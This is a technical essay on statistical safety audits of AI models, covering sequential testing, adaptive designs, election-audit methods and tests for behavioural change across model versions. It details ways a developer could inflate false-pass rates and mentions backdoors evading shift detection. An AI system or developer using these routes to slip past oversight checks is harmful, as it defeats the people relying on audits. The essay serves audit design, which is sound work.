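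Leonard Savage showed that there is a limit to how often a Bayesian can be misled if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1. His example was an urn containing either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls, replacing each one, until the evidence favours the mostly red urn by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so the drawing stops when there have been three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that point is 1 in 27. In general, the chance that the evidence will ever favour a false hypothesis over the true one by at least 10 to 1 is at most 1 in 10, the same limit as on a bettor's chance of turning $1 into $10 at fair odds.

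Savage's limit also covers a hypothesis that includes many values, but only as an average over the prior. He conceded that if the true value is slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, a determined experimenter is "almost sure to succeed" in misleading the Bayesian. He thought this acceptable because the Bayesian was confident from the start that the true value was not so close to the boundary.

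Suppose an auditor with a uniform prior passes a model as soon as the probability of compliance exceeds 95%, and the developer may continue the audit indefinitely. Zhou and Ji prove a bound for such rules that holds however often the auditor checks the results. If models really came from the uniform prior, at most 5% of those that passed would be bad, and at most 0.28% of bad models would ever pass. But a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would be certain to pass eventually.

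The average is so low because most bad models under a uniform prior are far worse than the standard, with failure rates such as 20%, 50% or 90%. Only about 1 in 95 of these bad models has a failure rate between 5% and 6%. Real developers have a reason to stop improving a model once it seems close to the standard, so borderline models are probably much more common than a uniform prior implies.

With a limited number of looks, the false-pass risk is lower but still grows with each added look. Zhou and Ji calculated it for a trial of up to 1,000 patients that stops once the probability of a benefit exceeds 95%, using a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For a drug with no effect, the false-positive rate was 5% with one look, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with a look after every patient. These figures are close to those for repeated p-values because, with a vague prior, the posterior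 probability of no benefit nearly equals a one-sided p-value that ignores the stopping rule. For C, the two are 0.23 and 0.24.

Zhou and Ji also report Donald Berry's reply, from the 1980s, that nobody can plan to reach a 95% probability of a benefit. If the probability is now 94%, its expected value after the next observation is also 94%. This is true for someone who believes the prior, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to deal with a borderline model.

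By 1959, Barnard himself had come to think that the stopping rule was irrelevant only when choosing among hypotheses that each assign definite probabilities to the data. His counterexample was a researcher who vows to test for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard said he would consider how long the researcher took to succeed, and treat a very late success as very weak evidence. This is close to ranking results by stage. Savage replied that the alternatives in that example were clear enough. They seem even clearer in an audit, where every possible failure rate gives a definite probability for every count.

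### Evidence and reliability

The modern form of Armitage's objection concerns how often a method misleads, even if no conclusion is guaranteed. Error Statistics (2025), a blog on the philosophy of statistics, argues that a p-value should accumulate the chances of a false positive up to the point where the experiment stopped. Fletcher tries to make the case in terms that a Bayesian could accept. Suppose that either 50% or 60% of the flies in a population have white eyes. One biologist stops as soon as the data favour 60% at all, or after seven flies if they never do. Another always catches seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, the first biologist ends up with evidence for 60% in 73% of experiments, and the second does in 50%. Yet if both catch the same seven flies, the likelihood principle requires them to report the same evidence.

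Fletcher argues that such a large difference in reliability should matter. A Bayesian can answer that the evidence in this example is often too weak to act on, since one white-eyed fly favours 60% by only 1.2 to 1. Savage's limit is restrictive when the required ratio is large. Fletcher admits that committed supporters of the principle may accept the result.

Recent work has also clarified which Bayesian measures keep their error guarantees under optional stopping. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, after averaging each over its prior. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that the Bayes factor's expected value is 1 if the data come from the null hypothesis averaged over its prior. The expected value can be larger than 1 for particular parameter values within the null.

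In the running example, the difference is drastic. If the auditor divides the uniform prior at 5%, a single harmless response gives a Bayes factor of 2.05 in favour of compliance, because the average non-compliant model gives harmful responses more than half the time. For a model at exactly 5%, the expected Bayes factor after one prompt is 1.95. Fourteen harmless responses in a row bring it to 22, and such a model produces 14 in a row 49% of the time. An auditor who used a Bayes factor of 20 as a pass mark, expecting the 5% guarantee of an e-process, would pass this model about half the time within 14 prompts. (The posterior probability of compliance would be only 54%, because the uniform prior starts at 5%.)

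Priors chosen by a formal rule can make the posterior depend on the stopping rule. Zhou and Ji note that the Jeffreys prior, a common default, depends on the sampling plan. Two auditors who use it with the same data but different plans can therefore reach different posteriors, which violates the likelihood principle.

### What a regulator would still lack

A regulator who adopted this approach would need a prior that developers, auditors and the public could all accept. The table shows the probability that the true failure rate is below 5% under the uniform prior and two others, one centred on a failure rate of 8% and the other on 2%. Each of these two carries about as much weight as 100 earlier prompts, and an auditor might arrive at either, depending on which earlier models they had seen.

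| Record | Uniform prior | Prior centred on 8% | Prior centred on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 failures in 200 | 97% | 82% | 99.8% |
| B: 9 in 400 | 99.6% | 96% | 99.95% |
| C: 35 in 800 | 77% | 64% | 90% |
| C's fourth audit alone: 3 in 200 | 99% | 89% | 99.9% |

With a 95% threshold, B passes and C fails under all three priors, but A's result depends on the prior. More data would reduce the disagreement. Historical records could supply a prior, but Zhou and Ji warn that past success rates may bias the assessment of a new drug and draw companies towards fields with good records. If audits used such a prior, a developer with a good record would need less evidence for its next model.

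The regulator would also lack a guaranteed limit on false passes. Patra and Jha list the internal consistency of Bayesian probabilities and the control of false positives as separate guarantees, and the value of the first depends on how good the model and prior are. Zhou and Ji say that regulators insist on control of false positives in large confirmatory trials. The designers of the BioNTech–Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine trial used a Bayesian method with four interim analyses, but set its boundaries so that the overall false-positive risk was 2.5%.

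In Zhou and Ji's example, keeping the risk at 5% over five looks requires raising the required probability from 95% to 98.3%. They prefer this to a more sceptical prior, which would change the reported evidence as well as the decision. They argue that the likelihood principle allows it because the principle concerns what the data show about one drug, while an approval rule also affects which drugs companies submit later. An auditor could do the same with C by reporting the 77% as evidence and setting a stricter threshold for a pass. But the right threshold depends on the number of looks, so the auditor would again have to know how many chances the developer had.

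## What happens when the developer chooses the timing, sample size or pass mark

The stagewise p-values calculated so far assume that somebody fixed the number of audits, their sizes and their pass marks in advance. A developer whose model keeps failing will want to change all three. Some of these changes are harmless, but others can make the p-value worthless.

### Giving up, adding audits and testing on after a pass

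A developer can't cause a false pass by abandoning its audit programme. If developers sometimes do this, a borderline model reaches the later audits less often than the stagewise formula assumes, so the p-value calculated for a late pass is slightly too large.

The exception is a scheme whose false-pass calculation assumes that some developers will stop after a failed audit. Suppose the rules allow two audits of 200 prompts with a pass mark of 4, but end the programme if the first audit has 10 or more failures. A borderline model then gets a second audit only 43% of the time, and its chance of a false pass is 3.8%. If developer C, with 11 failures, persuades the auditor to allow a second audit anyway, and others do the same, that chance rises back to 5.2%. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) report in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* that trial committees tend to treat such stopping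 rules as advice. They therefore prefer to calculate pass marks as if the rules did not exist. That seems even wiser for audits, since a developer with a product to launch usually has a reason to continue.

Adding an audit beyond the plan is safe if enough of the permitted risk is left. A developer promised one audit with a pass mark of 4 has used 2.6 percentage points of the permitted 5%. If the developer fails and adds a second audit with a pass mark of 3, a bare pass would have a stagewise p-value of 0.035. With a pass mark of 4, the p-value would be 0.052, which is above the 5% limit. If the original plan had used the whole 5%, no extra audit could produce a significant result.

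Continuing to test after a pass doesn't raise the false-pass risk either. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, give an example from elections, where officials draw ballots at random to check a reported result. The sample meets the standard at the 22nd ballot, fails it at the 40th and 60th, and meets it again at the 80th. The pass at the 22nd ballot stands because the error calculation already includes every sample that passes at any point. Zagórski and colleagues admit this would be awkward to explain to the public.

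This would be awkward in AI audits too. If developer A passed with 4 failures and then recorded 15 in another 200 prompts, its overall failure rate would be 4.75% and its pooled p-value about 0.47, but its stagewise p-value would still be 0.026. A regulator can let the pass stand for the purpose of error control and still insist on seeing the later results.

### Choosing when to look at accumulating data

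In Lan and DeMets's version of error spending, the investigators choose a function *α*\*(*t*), which gives the total false-positive risk they may have used by the time a fraction *t* of the planned data is in. At each look, they set the pass mark so that the total risk so far equals the function's value. One common choice is

$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left\{1 - \Phi\left(z_{\alpha/2}/\sqrt{t}\right)\right\}$$

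where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a standard normal variable exceeds *z*_{α/2} with probability *α*/2. This function imitates the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. For a one-sided risk of 2.5% and looks at 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, it gives pass marks of 4.88, 2.96 and 1.97.

The investigators may look at the results as often and whenever they like, without announcing it. But they may not change the function or the planned total because of the results, and strictly speaking they must not use the results to choose when to look either. Committees often break this last condition by meeting sooner when a trial is close to its pass mark.

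Changing the schedule of looks in response to interim results makes little difference to the error rate. Proschan and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which Lan and DeMets doubled the number of future looks whenever the z-score was between 80% and 100% of the pass mark. The error rate hardly changed. In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw looked for the worst that a committee could do with an "intention to cheat". In trials with three looks, they fixed the first and last and searched for the timing of the middle one that made a later false positive most likely. The error rate rose by no more than about a tenth, for instance from 2.5% to 2.75%.

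Part of the reason is that an extra look just after a near miss helps little. In one example, the pass mark is 2.68 when 60% of the data are in and 2.71 for another look at 60.01%, so the investigators would need to reach a slightly higher mark with almost the same data.

### Choosing how much data to collect

Choosing the sample size after seeing results does more damage. Suppose an audit of 200 prompts ends with 5 failures, one too many to pass, and the developer asks for eight more prompts. If all eight responses are harmless, the total is 5 failures in 208, with a nominal p-value of 0.049, which is low enough to pass. A borderline model gives eight harmless responses 66% of the time, so this extension alone raises the audit's false-pass risk from 2.6% to 5.0%. A developer with 6 failures could do the same with 34 more prompts.

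Proschan and Hunsberger worked out the worst case in 1995 for normal data collected in two batches. The experimenter picks the size of the second batch after seeing the first, then tests the pooled data as if the total had been fixed all along. The false-positive risk can then be as high as

$$\alpha + \tfrac{1}{4}\, e^{-z_\alpha^2/2}$$

which is 11.5% for a 5% test and 6.2% for a 2.5% test. To reach this maximum, the experimenter stops at once if the first batch already passes. If the first batch points the wrong way, the experimenter collects so much new data that the first batch hardly matters. Otherwise, the best total is the one at which the current trend, if it continued, would just reach the pass mark.

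Some increases in sample size are therefore safe even without a correction. If the current trend would be enough to pass at the planned size, adding data moves the experimenter further from the worst case and does not raise the risk.

The risk is higher still when experimenters can also change how they split patients between treatment and control, or start with two treatments and keep the better one. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014) calculated the risk in these cases in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*.

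| Planned risk | Worst case: total size chosen | Size and split chosen | Size and split chosen, better of two treatments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 2.5% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 18.7% | 25.0% |

The experimenter must know the true average in the control group to reach the figures in the last two columns. That is rare in medicine, but when an audit compares a new model with its predecessor, the developer may know the predecessor's failure rate very well.

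Trials often reduce the problem by hiding which patients received the treatment from whoever sets the sample size. According to *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, the effect on the error rate is then usually negligible in reasonably large samples. But Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, show that the error rate can still rise if the investigators also see a second outcome that the treatment does affect. The rise is greater when the two outcomes are strongly correlated. An auditor would find it hard to hide the results from a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can read the responses and count the failures.

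### Declaring each audit before it starts

If each audit uses a fresh sample, the developer can use all earlier results to choose the next audit's number of prompts and pass mark, as long as it declares both before that audit. The stagewise formula remains valid, meaning that for any level *u*, a borderline model's chance of ever getting a stagewise p-value of *u* or less is at most *u*.

To prove this, let *S* be the product of (1 − *α*ⱼ) over the audits failed so far, where *α*ⱼ is the chance that a borderline model passes audit *j*. The proof shows that the model's remaining chance of a p-value of *u* or less is at most

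$$V(S) = 1 - \frac{1-u}{S}$$

or zero if this is negative. A pass at the next audit with nominal p-value *p*ₖ has a stagewise p-value of 1 − *S*(1 − *p*ₖ). This is at most *u* when *p*ₖ is at most *V*(*S*), so there are two cases to check.

If the developer chooses a pass mark with *α* greater than *V*(*S*), only passes with *p*ₖ up to *V*(*S*) are good enough. Their probability is at most *V*(*S*), and after a failure no later pass can be good enough. If *α* is *V*(*S*) or less, every pass is good enough, and a failure leaves the developer with *S*(1 − *α*). The total chance is then

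$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\left[1 - \frac{1-u}{S(1-\alpha)}\right] = 1 - \frac{1-u}{S} = V(S)$$

The developer's choice of *α* cancels out, so no choice of size or pass mark can improve on *V*(*S*). Before the first audit, *S* = 1 and *V*(1) = *u*. The actual chance is often lower because counts are whole numbers.

The argument works because earlier results can influence a new audit only through its design. Once the developer has fixed the design, the results on fresh prompts don't depend on earlier results. Proschan and colleagues make the same point about trials whose second stage depends on the first.

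Under the halving schedule for spending the 5%, the first four pass marks are 3, 3, 2 and 2. After C fails three audits, *S* is 0.980 and *V*(*S*) is 3.0% for *u* = 0.05. C may therefore raise its fourth pass mark from 2 to 4, which carries a risk of 2.6%, if it does so before the fourth audit starts. The 3 failures in that audit are then a pass, with a stagewise p-value of 0.029.

The proof does not cover pass marks set afterwards. If C could claim after the fourth audit that the first three had required a perfect score, its p-value would drop to 0.0092, almost the same as the nominal 0.0090.

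Pass marks of zero are legitimate if the developer declares them in advance. They turn the first audits into practice runs, each using only 0.0035% of the permitted risk. The developer can learn how good its model is from these runs and choose a suitable size for the real audit. The false-pass guarantee still holds, but C's 32 failures in the practice runs would have no effect on its p-value.

### Redesigning a programme without discarding results

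Combination tests keep the earlier results. In Bauer and Köhne's 1994 version, each of the two stages gets its own p-value, and the test passes at the 5% level if their product is 0.0087 or less. As with fresh-sample audits, the investigators can redesign the second stage after seeing the first.

Developer B's two audits have nominal p-values of 0.062 and 0.026. Their product is 0.0016, so B passes, although its stagewise p-value on separate samples was 0.052. However, the first audit is harder to pass under this rule. Developer A's p-value of 0.026 would not be enough, so A would need a second audit with 8 failures or fewer.

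*Recursive combination tests* (Brannath, Posch and Bauer, 2002) extends the method to any number of stages. After each stage, the investigators decide whether the next will be the last. If not, they replace the next stage's p-value with the result of another combination test, which they can design using everything they have learned so far. They calculate the overall p-value by working backwards from the last stage. With the product rule at every step, C's third and fourth audits combine to 0.043. Adding the second audit gives 0.096, and adding the first gives 0.25. This is very close to C's pooled p-value of 0.24, so C's earlier failures now count in full.

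A more general method comes from Muller and Schafer (2001), in *Adaptive Group Sequential Designs for Clinical Trials*. Before changing the plan, the investigators calculate the chance that the old plan would still produce a false positive, given the data so far. They may then switch to any new plan with the same chance:

$$P_0(\text{pass under old plan} \mid \text{data so far}) = P_0(\text{pass under new plan} \mid \text{data so far})$$

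Gutjahr (2015), in *Adaptive Dunnett Tests based on conditional-rejection-probabilities*, states that if the two conditional probabilities are always equal, the overall error rates are equal too.

In the two-look design with pooled prompts and pass marks of 4 in 200 and 11 in 400, B has 5 failures at the first look, so it can still pass with up to 6 more, which a borderline model would achieve 12.4% of the time. B may therefore replace the remaining 200 prompts with 800, as long as a borderline model's chance of passing stays at or below 12.4%. This allows up to 32 failures in the new batch, which gives a borderline model a 10.9% chance of passing. C has 11 failures at the first look and could pass only with no failures in the second batch, which has a probability of 0.0035% for a borderline model. C may also redesign its programme, but must keep that chance at or below 0.0035%. For a developer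 who has failed the last planned look, the limit is zero, so no redesign can lead to a pass.

Stagewise ordering has to be adjusted after such a change. Robertson and colleagues point out that the possible outcomes of an adaptive trial depend on the rule for adapting it, and an improvised redesign has no rule. Gao and colleagues solve this by finding the result under the original plan that would have been equally extreme, given the data at the time of the change, and using its stagewise p-value. For example, B might record 28 failures in its 800 new prompts. A borderline model would have a 2.64% chance of 28 or fewer failures in those prompts, and the same chance of 4 or fewer in the 200 prompts originally planned. B's result would therefore count as 9 failures in 400, which has a stagewise p-value of 0.028.

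In *An algorithm for the calculation of exact confidence*, Hack (2007) considers recursive combination tests about as flexible as Muller and Schafer's method but harder to apply to group sequential designs.

Flexibility can also waste data. One common method fixes the weight of each stage in advance and keeps it even if the sample sizes change. With equal weights, a first z-score of 0 and a second of 2.5 combine to 1.77, below the usual 1.96, however large the second stage was. Proschan and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Tsiatis and Mehta that an ordinary group sequential design can always beat a two-look adaptive one, but point out that the better design may need 200 looks.

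### Minerva and Providence

Election auditors have faced the same choice between efficiency and flexibility. In a risk-limiting audit, the null hypothesis is that the reported winner did not win, and the risk limit is the highest permitted chance of confirming a wrong result. Officials draw ballots in rounds and can count every ballot by hand if the sample never provides enough evidence to confirm the reported winner.

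The most popular method, BRAVO, uses a likelihood ratio. If *k* of *n* sampled ballots are for the reported winner, whose reported share is *p*, the audit confirms the result when

$$\sigma = \frac{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}{(1/2)^n} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This is the same as a bettor's wealth reaching 1/*α*, so officials can choose round sizes as they go. But BRAVO was built for checks after every ballot and is inefficient with large rounds.

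Minerva, which Zagórski and colleagues introduced, compares the tails of two distributions instead. In round *j*, it confirms the result when

$$\tau_j = \frac{P_a(K_j \ge k_j \text{ and no earlier pass})}{P_0(K_j \ge k_j \text{ and no earlier pass})} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where *P*ₐ assumes that the reported shares are right and *P*₀ assumes a tie. Suppose the winner's reported share is 75%, the risk limit is 10%, and 32 of the first 50 ballots are for the winner. The likelihood ratio is only 1.65, well short of 10. But a correctly reported winner would get 32 or more of the 50 ballots 97% of the time, and a tied candidate only 3.2% of the time. The tail ratio is about 30, so Minerva confirms the result. It needs 31 ballots for the winner where BRAVO needs 34.

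In every round of Minerva, the chance of confirming a tie is at most *α* times the chance of confirming a correct result. The chances of confirming a correct result add up to at most 1 across all rounds, so the total risk is at most *α*, the risk limit.

The proof that Minerva stays within its risk limit requires officials to fix the round sizes in advance. In later rounds, the tail probabilities combine all the earlier samples that could have failed, on the assumption that each would have led to a next round of the same size. If officials draw a small round after a near miss and a large one after a bad sample, these probabilities are wrong and the proof no longer applies, though nobody seems to have shown that Minerva then exceeds its risk limit.

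Providence removes this restriction. Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski (2022), in *PROVIDENCE*, use the likelihood ratio for all the ballots from earlier rounds and the tail ratio for the new ones:

$$\omega_j = \sigma(\text{earlier ballots}) \times \tau_1(\text{new ballots}) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first round is identical to Minerva's. In later rounds, the inequality that limits the risk holds separately for each possible earlier sample. Officials can therefore pick a different round size for each one, and the total risk across all samples is still at most *α*. Broadrick and colleagues prove that this holds even when an adversary chooses every round size after seeing the ballots.

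The example is a two-candidate race with a margin of 1% and a risk limit of 10%. Officials want a 90% chance of confirming a correct result in each round. The first round has 17,272 ballots, and the audit passes if at least 8,725 of them are for the winner. Minerva follows a standard schedule in which the second round brings the total to 2.5 times the number of ballots in the first.

| Ballots for the winner in round 1 | Minerva: total ballots after round 2 | Chance of confirming in round 2 | Providence: total ballots after round 2 | Chance of confirming in round 2 |
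|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,724 | 43,180 | 95% | 34,078 | 90% |
| 8,637 | 43,180 | 73% | 58,007 | 90% |

After the near miss, Providence saves about 9,100 ballots. The first round's likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so the new ballots need a tail ratio of only about 4.1. In the worse sample, where the winner leads by two ballots, the likelihood ratio is 0.43, so the new ballots need a tail ratio of about 23.

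This flexibility appears to require few extra ballots. In 10,000 simulated audits using the 2020 presidential margin in Texas, Providence needed about as many ballots as Minerva, and both needed far fewer than BRAVO. Rhode Island tried Providence in February 2022 on a local vote about school buildings. A single round of 140 ballots confirmed the result with a measured risk of 4.2%.

The rule carries over to AI audits if failures replace ballots. In this example, the failure rate is 5% under the null hypothesis and 2% under the alternative. The risk limit is 5%, so the combined ratio must reach 20. The pass mark for a first audit of 200 prompts is again 4 failures. B's 5 failures give a likelihood ratio of 4.4, so its next batch needs a tail ratio of about 4.5. B could run 200 more prompts and pass with up to 6 failures, or run 100 more and pass with up to 2. A model with a true failure rate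 of 2% would pass 89% of the time with the larger batch and 68% with the smaller one. C had 11 failures in the first audit, so it would not pass even if a second audit of 200 prompts found no failures.

### What the developer can safely control

A developer can safely decide when to run the next audit, how many prompts to use, how strict to make the pass mark and when to give up. It has to register each decision before the audit starts, and the auditor has to draw the prompts and set the total false-pass risk.

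With fresh samples, the auditor only has to keep track of *S*, multiplying it by 1 − *α* after each failed audit. Once *S* falls below 0.95, no later pass can be significant at the 5% level. Audits that the developer abandons partway through should count as failures at the full *α*. Otherwise, a developer who can see the responses could cancel every audit that starts badly without lowering *S*.

With pooled prompts, Providence gives the developer almost as much freedom and also counts earlier failures. The auditor should fix the alternative failure rate in advance because the rule's proof assumes that it stays the same. Under either method, the developer must not be able to revise a pass mark or extend an audit after seeing its results, unless the original plan allowed the change or the auditor applies a conditional error calculation.

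## Whether successive audits test the same model

A developer whose model fails an audit usually retrains it or adds a filter before submitting it again, so the next audit tests a new version. A stagewise p-value and a bettor's running wealth each measure evidence against one null hypothesis, but each version has its own null hypothesis, namely that this version fails the standard.

Suppose developer C retrained its model after the third audit. Version one then had 11, 9 and 12 failures in its three audits of 200 prompts, and version two had 3 failures in its only audit.

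### A fresh start or a shared budget

If each version is a separate hypothesis, version one's failures don't count against version two. Version two passed at its first attempt, with a p-value of 0.009, and would pass even under the halving schedule, which allows 3 failures at a first audit. Treating the versions separately seems fair to a developer that has really fixed its model.

Developers can easily produce new versions of a model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from the finding that rerunning the same training procedure with only the random elements changed can produce equally accurate models that treat social groups differently. They want companies to search among such models for the fairest one, and they give a rule for when to stop. But a developer could also retrain just to get another audit.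 If it submits 100 versions, all with a true failure rate of 6%, it has a 47% chance of at least one pass under the constant pass mark of 4.

The alternative is to limit the chance that any version below the standard passes, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The stagewise p-value remains valid for this even if the developer changes the model after every audit. The proof in the previous section needs only the added step that auditing a version that meets the standard never raises the remaining risk of a false pass. Passing such a version is not an error, and failing it uses up some of the permitted risk. C's p-value is therefore 0.086 whether or not it retrained. Under the halving schedule the fourth pass mark is 2, so version two fails.

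This makes it moderately harder for a model that has really been repaired to pass after earlier failures. If version two has a true failure rate of 2%, it would have a 43% chance of passing a first audit and a 24% chance of passing a fourth. With 300 prompts, the fourth audit could allow 5 failures without exceeding its share of the risk, and version two would pass 44% of the time. C therefore needs about 100 extra prompts to make up for its three failed audits, which seems a reasonable burden for closing the loophole.

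The law sometimes requires a developer to change a model before it is assessed again. Under the EU AI Act, independent assessors called notified bodies check some high-risk systems. Point 4.6 of the European Commission's *Annex VII*, as it stood in April 2026, states that if a system is refused a certificate because of its training data, "re-training of the AI system will be needed" before the developer applies for another assessment. A second application after such a refusal therefore concerns a changed model. Point 4.6 does not limit the number of applications or set an error rate across them.

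### Why evidence should not carry over

Audits can share the permitted risk without pooling their data. C's 35 failures in 800 prompts give a rate of 4.4%, but if C retrained between audits, that rate is an average over two different models.

Carrying good results forward is more dangerous. Developer A's bettor had $11 after one audit with 4 failures, and needs $20 for a pass. Suppose A swaps in a cheaper model with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and the auditor lets the bettor keep the $11 and checks the wealth after every prompt. Nineteen harmless responses in a row are enough for a pass, and the new model produces them 38% of the time. The bettor's total would be good evidence that at least one of the two versions meets the standard, but the version the public would be using does not meet it.

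The auditor can avoid both problems by giving each version a new bettor with $1 and its own share of the 5%. Under the halving schedule, version one's bettor would need to reach $40 and version two's $80. The bettor for C's second version has reached $29. If that version's true failure rate is 2%, the bettor needs about 85 more prompts on average to reach $80. Version one's three audits used only one share, because an auditor can check a bettor's wealth at any time.

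Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves a guarantee of this kind for an unlimited sequence of model updates. Each update's audit uses fresh data and gets a share of one error budget, and the choice of the next update may depend on everything that happened before. Balachandran suggests a share proportional to 1/*k*² for update *k*, which shrinks much more slowly than a share that halves with each update. The table applies both schedules to the bettor and shows how many prompts a model with a true failure rate of 2% needs on average.

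| Version | Wealth needed, 1/*k*² shares | Average prompts | Wealth needed, halving shares | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | 290 | $40 | 300 |
| 2 | $132 | 400 | $80 | 360 |
| 10 | $3,290 | 670 | $20,480 | 820 |
| 100 | $329,000 | 1,050 | about 10³¹ dollars | 5,960 |

With 1/*k*² shares, the hundredth version needs less than four times as many prompts as the first, which is manageable for a developer that makes many honest attempts. If a developer submits a hundred bad versions, the chance that any of them passes is still at most 5%.

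### Looser limits for a long stream of versions

A developer that updates its model every month may object to an error budget that is never replenished. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for a more lenient policy. They treat each modification as a separate model, and note that the FDA in effect already gives developers a new budget because "each clinical trial resets the alpha-spending clock".

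One of their solutions counts bad approvals only within a moving window, such as the last 15 time points, so a developer regains budget as old tests leave the window. Another lets the developer earn budget by proving that a new version is better than the best earlier one. They don't reward ordinary approvals, because a developer could collect those by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

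Feng and colleagues also warn about "bio-creep", a gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to be nearly as good as the last. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 percentage points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. A policy that compared each version with the latest approved one let both measures fall well below their starting values. Their own policies largely prevented this by comparing each version with all previously approved ones. An audit against a fixed standard, such as a 5% failure rate, doesn't have this problem.

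Medical software is one case of a wider problem, which is controlling errors when hypotheses arrive one at a time. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for doing this. Many of them limit the false discovery rate, which for audits would be the expected share of passes that go to bad versions. This share depends heavily on what developers submit. If one version in ten is good, with a true failure rate of 2%, and the rest are bad, with a rate of 5%, about 27% of passes under the constant pass mark go to bad versions. If one in a hundred is good, 81% do.

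Limiting the false discovery rate makes sense for a company that runs thousands of experiments and can tolerate some mistakes. It suits safety audits less well, because a developer with many good versions could more easily get a bad one passed, and people who use the bad version gain nothing from the good ones.

### Testing whether behaviour changed

After a system is certified, point 4.7 of Annex VII requires a notified body to assess "any change to the AI system that could affect the compliance" of the system or its intended purpose. The body then decides whether the developer needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A statistical test of how much the system's behaviour changed could help with that decision.

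Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented such a test at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to tell the two models apart, and a bettor uses it to bet that they differ. After each prompt, the wealth becomes

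$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where *b*ₜ and *b*′ₜ are the two models' scores, *φ* is the network's output and *ε* is the amount of change that the auditor will tolerate. If the behaviour has changed by no more than *ε*, the average multiplier is at most 1, so reporting a change when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

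Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance for change and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

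They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five resulting models became more toxic. One of them, fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, ended up more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Developers therefore can't assume that a narrow update leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss a change that appears only on rare prompts, such as a hidden backdoor, and that it needs a reliable scoring program for the behaviour being tested. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) eases the second limit. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the two versions, and a blinded test then checks for that difference in new responses. This can find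 changes that nobody had thought to score.

Neither method can show that a model has stayed the same, because their null hypothesis is that nothing important changed. A developer that wants to keep its certificate needs to reject the hypothesis that something important did change. A detected change also should not give a developer that failed an audit a new error budget, since the change can just as easily make the model's behaviour worse.

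*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect. The auditor then tests the null hypothesis that the model's decisions changed on more than, say, 2% of all other inputs. The auditor can reject this hypothesis after checking 172 of those other inputs and finding no changes.

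Ordinary updates changed many answers outside the declared area. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a model on medical questions, 9.9% of its answers to other questions changed, although its accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Training the model to keep its old answers outside the declared area reduced the changes enough for many updates to earn a certificate at a 5% tolerance, but this training worked only for outputs such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing the prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update earned a certificate.

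Balachandran's method is similarly restricted, because its theory doesn't cover open-ended text. A developer that changes a certified chat model will therefore probably need a fresh audit. For classifiers, if two versions give different outputs on at most 1% of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than one percentage point, and nobody has to check which outputs are correct. In Balachandran's experiments, the method certified 56% of harmless updates.

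An auditor also has to know when the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that companies offer fixed versions of their models, but users have no practical way to check that a version stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name, in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a test that uses few tokens to check whether a model's parameters have changed. An auditor could run this test before and after each audit, but would then have to find out whether any change mattered.

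### When auditors reuse prompts

Good test prompts are expensive, so auditors may want to reuse them. A second audit on the same 200 prompts mostly repeats the first if the model hasn't changed. If the model has changed, the developer may have tuned the new version to those prompts.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately exploits repeated testing on the same data. The developer submitted 50 modifications of a model that was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. Each modification was tested on the same 100 cases at a 10% error level, and whenever one passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. At least one bad modification passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's accuracy score had risen by at least 0.02, when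 it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

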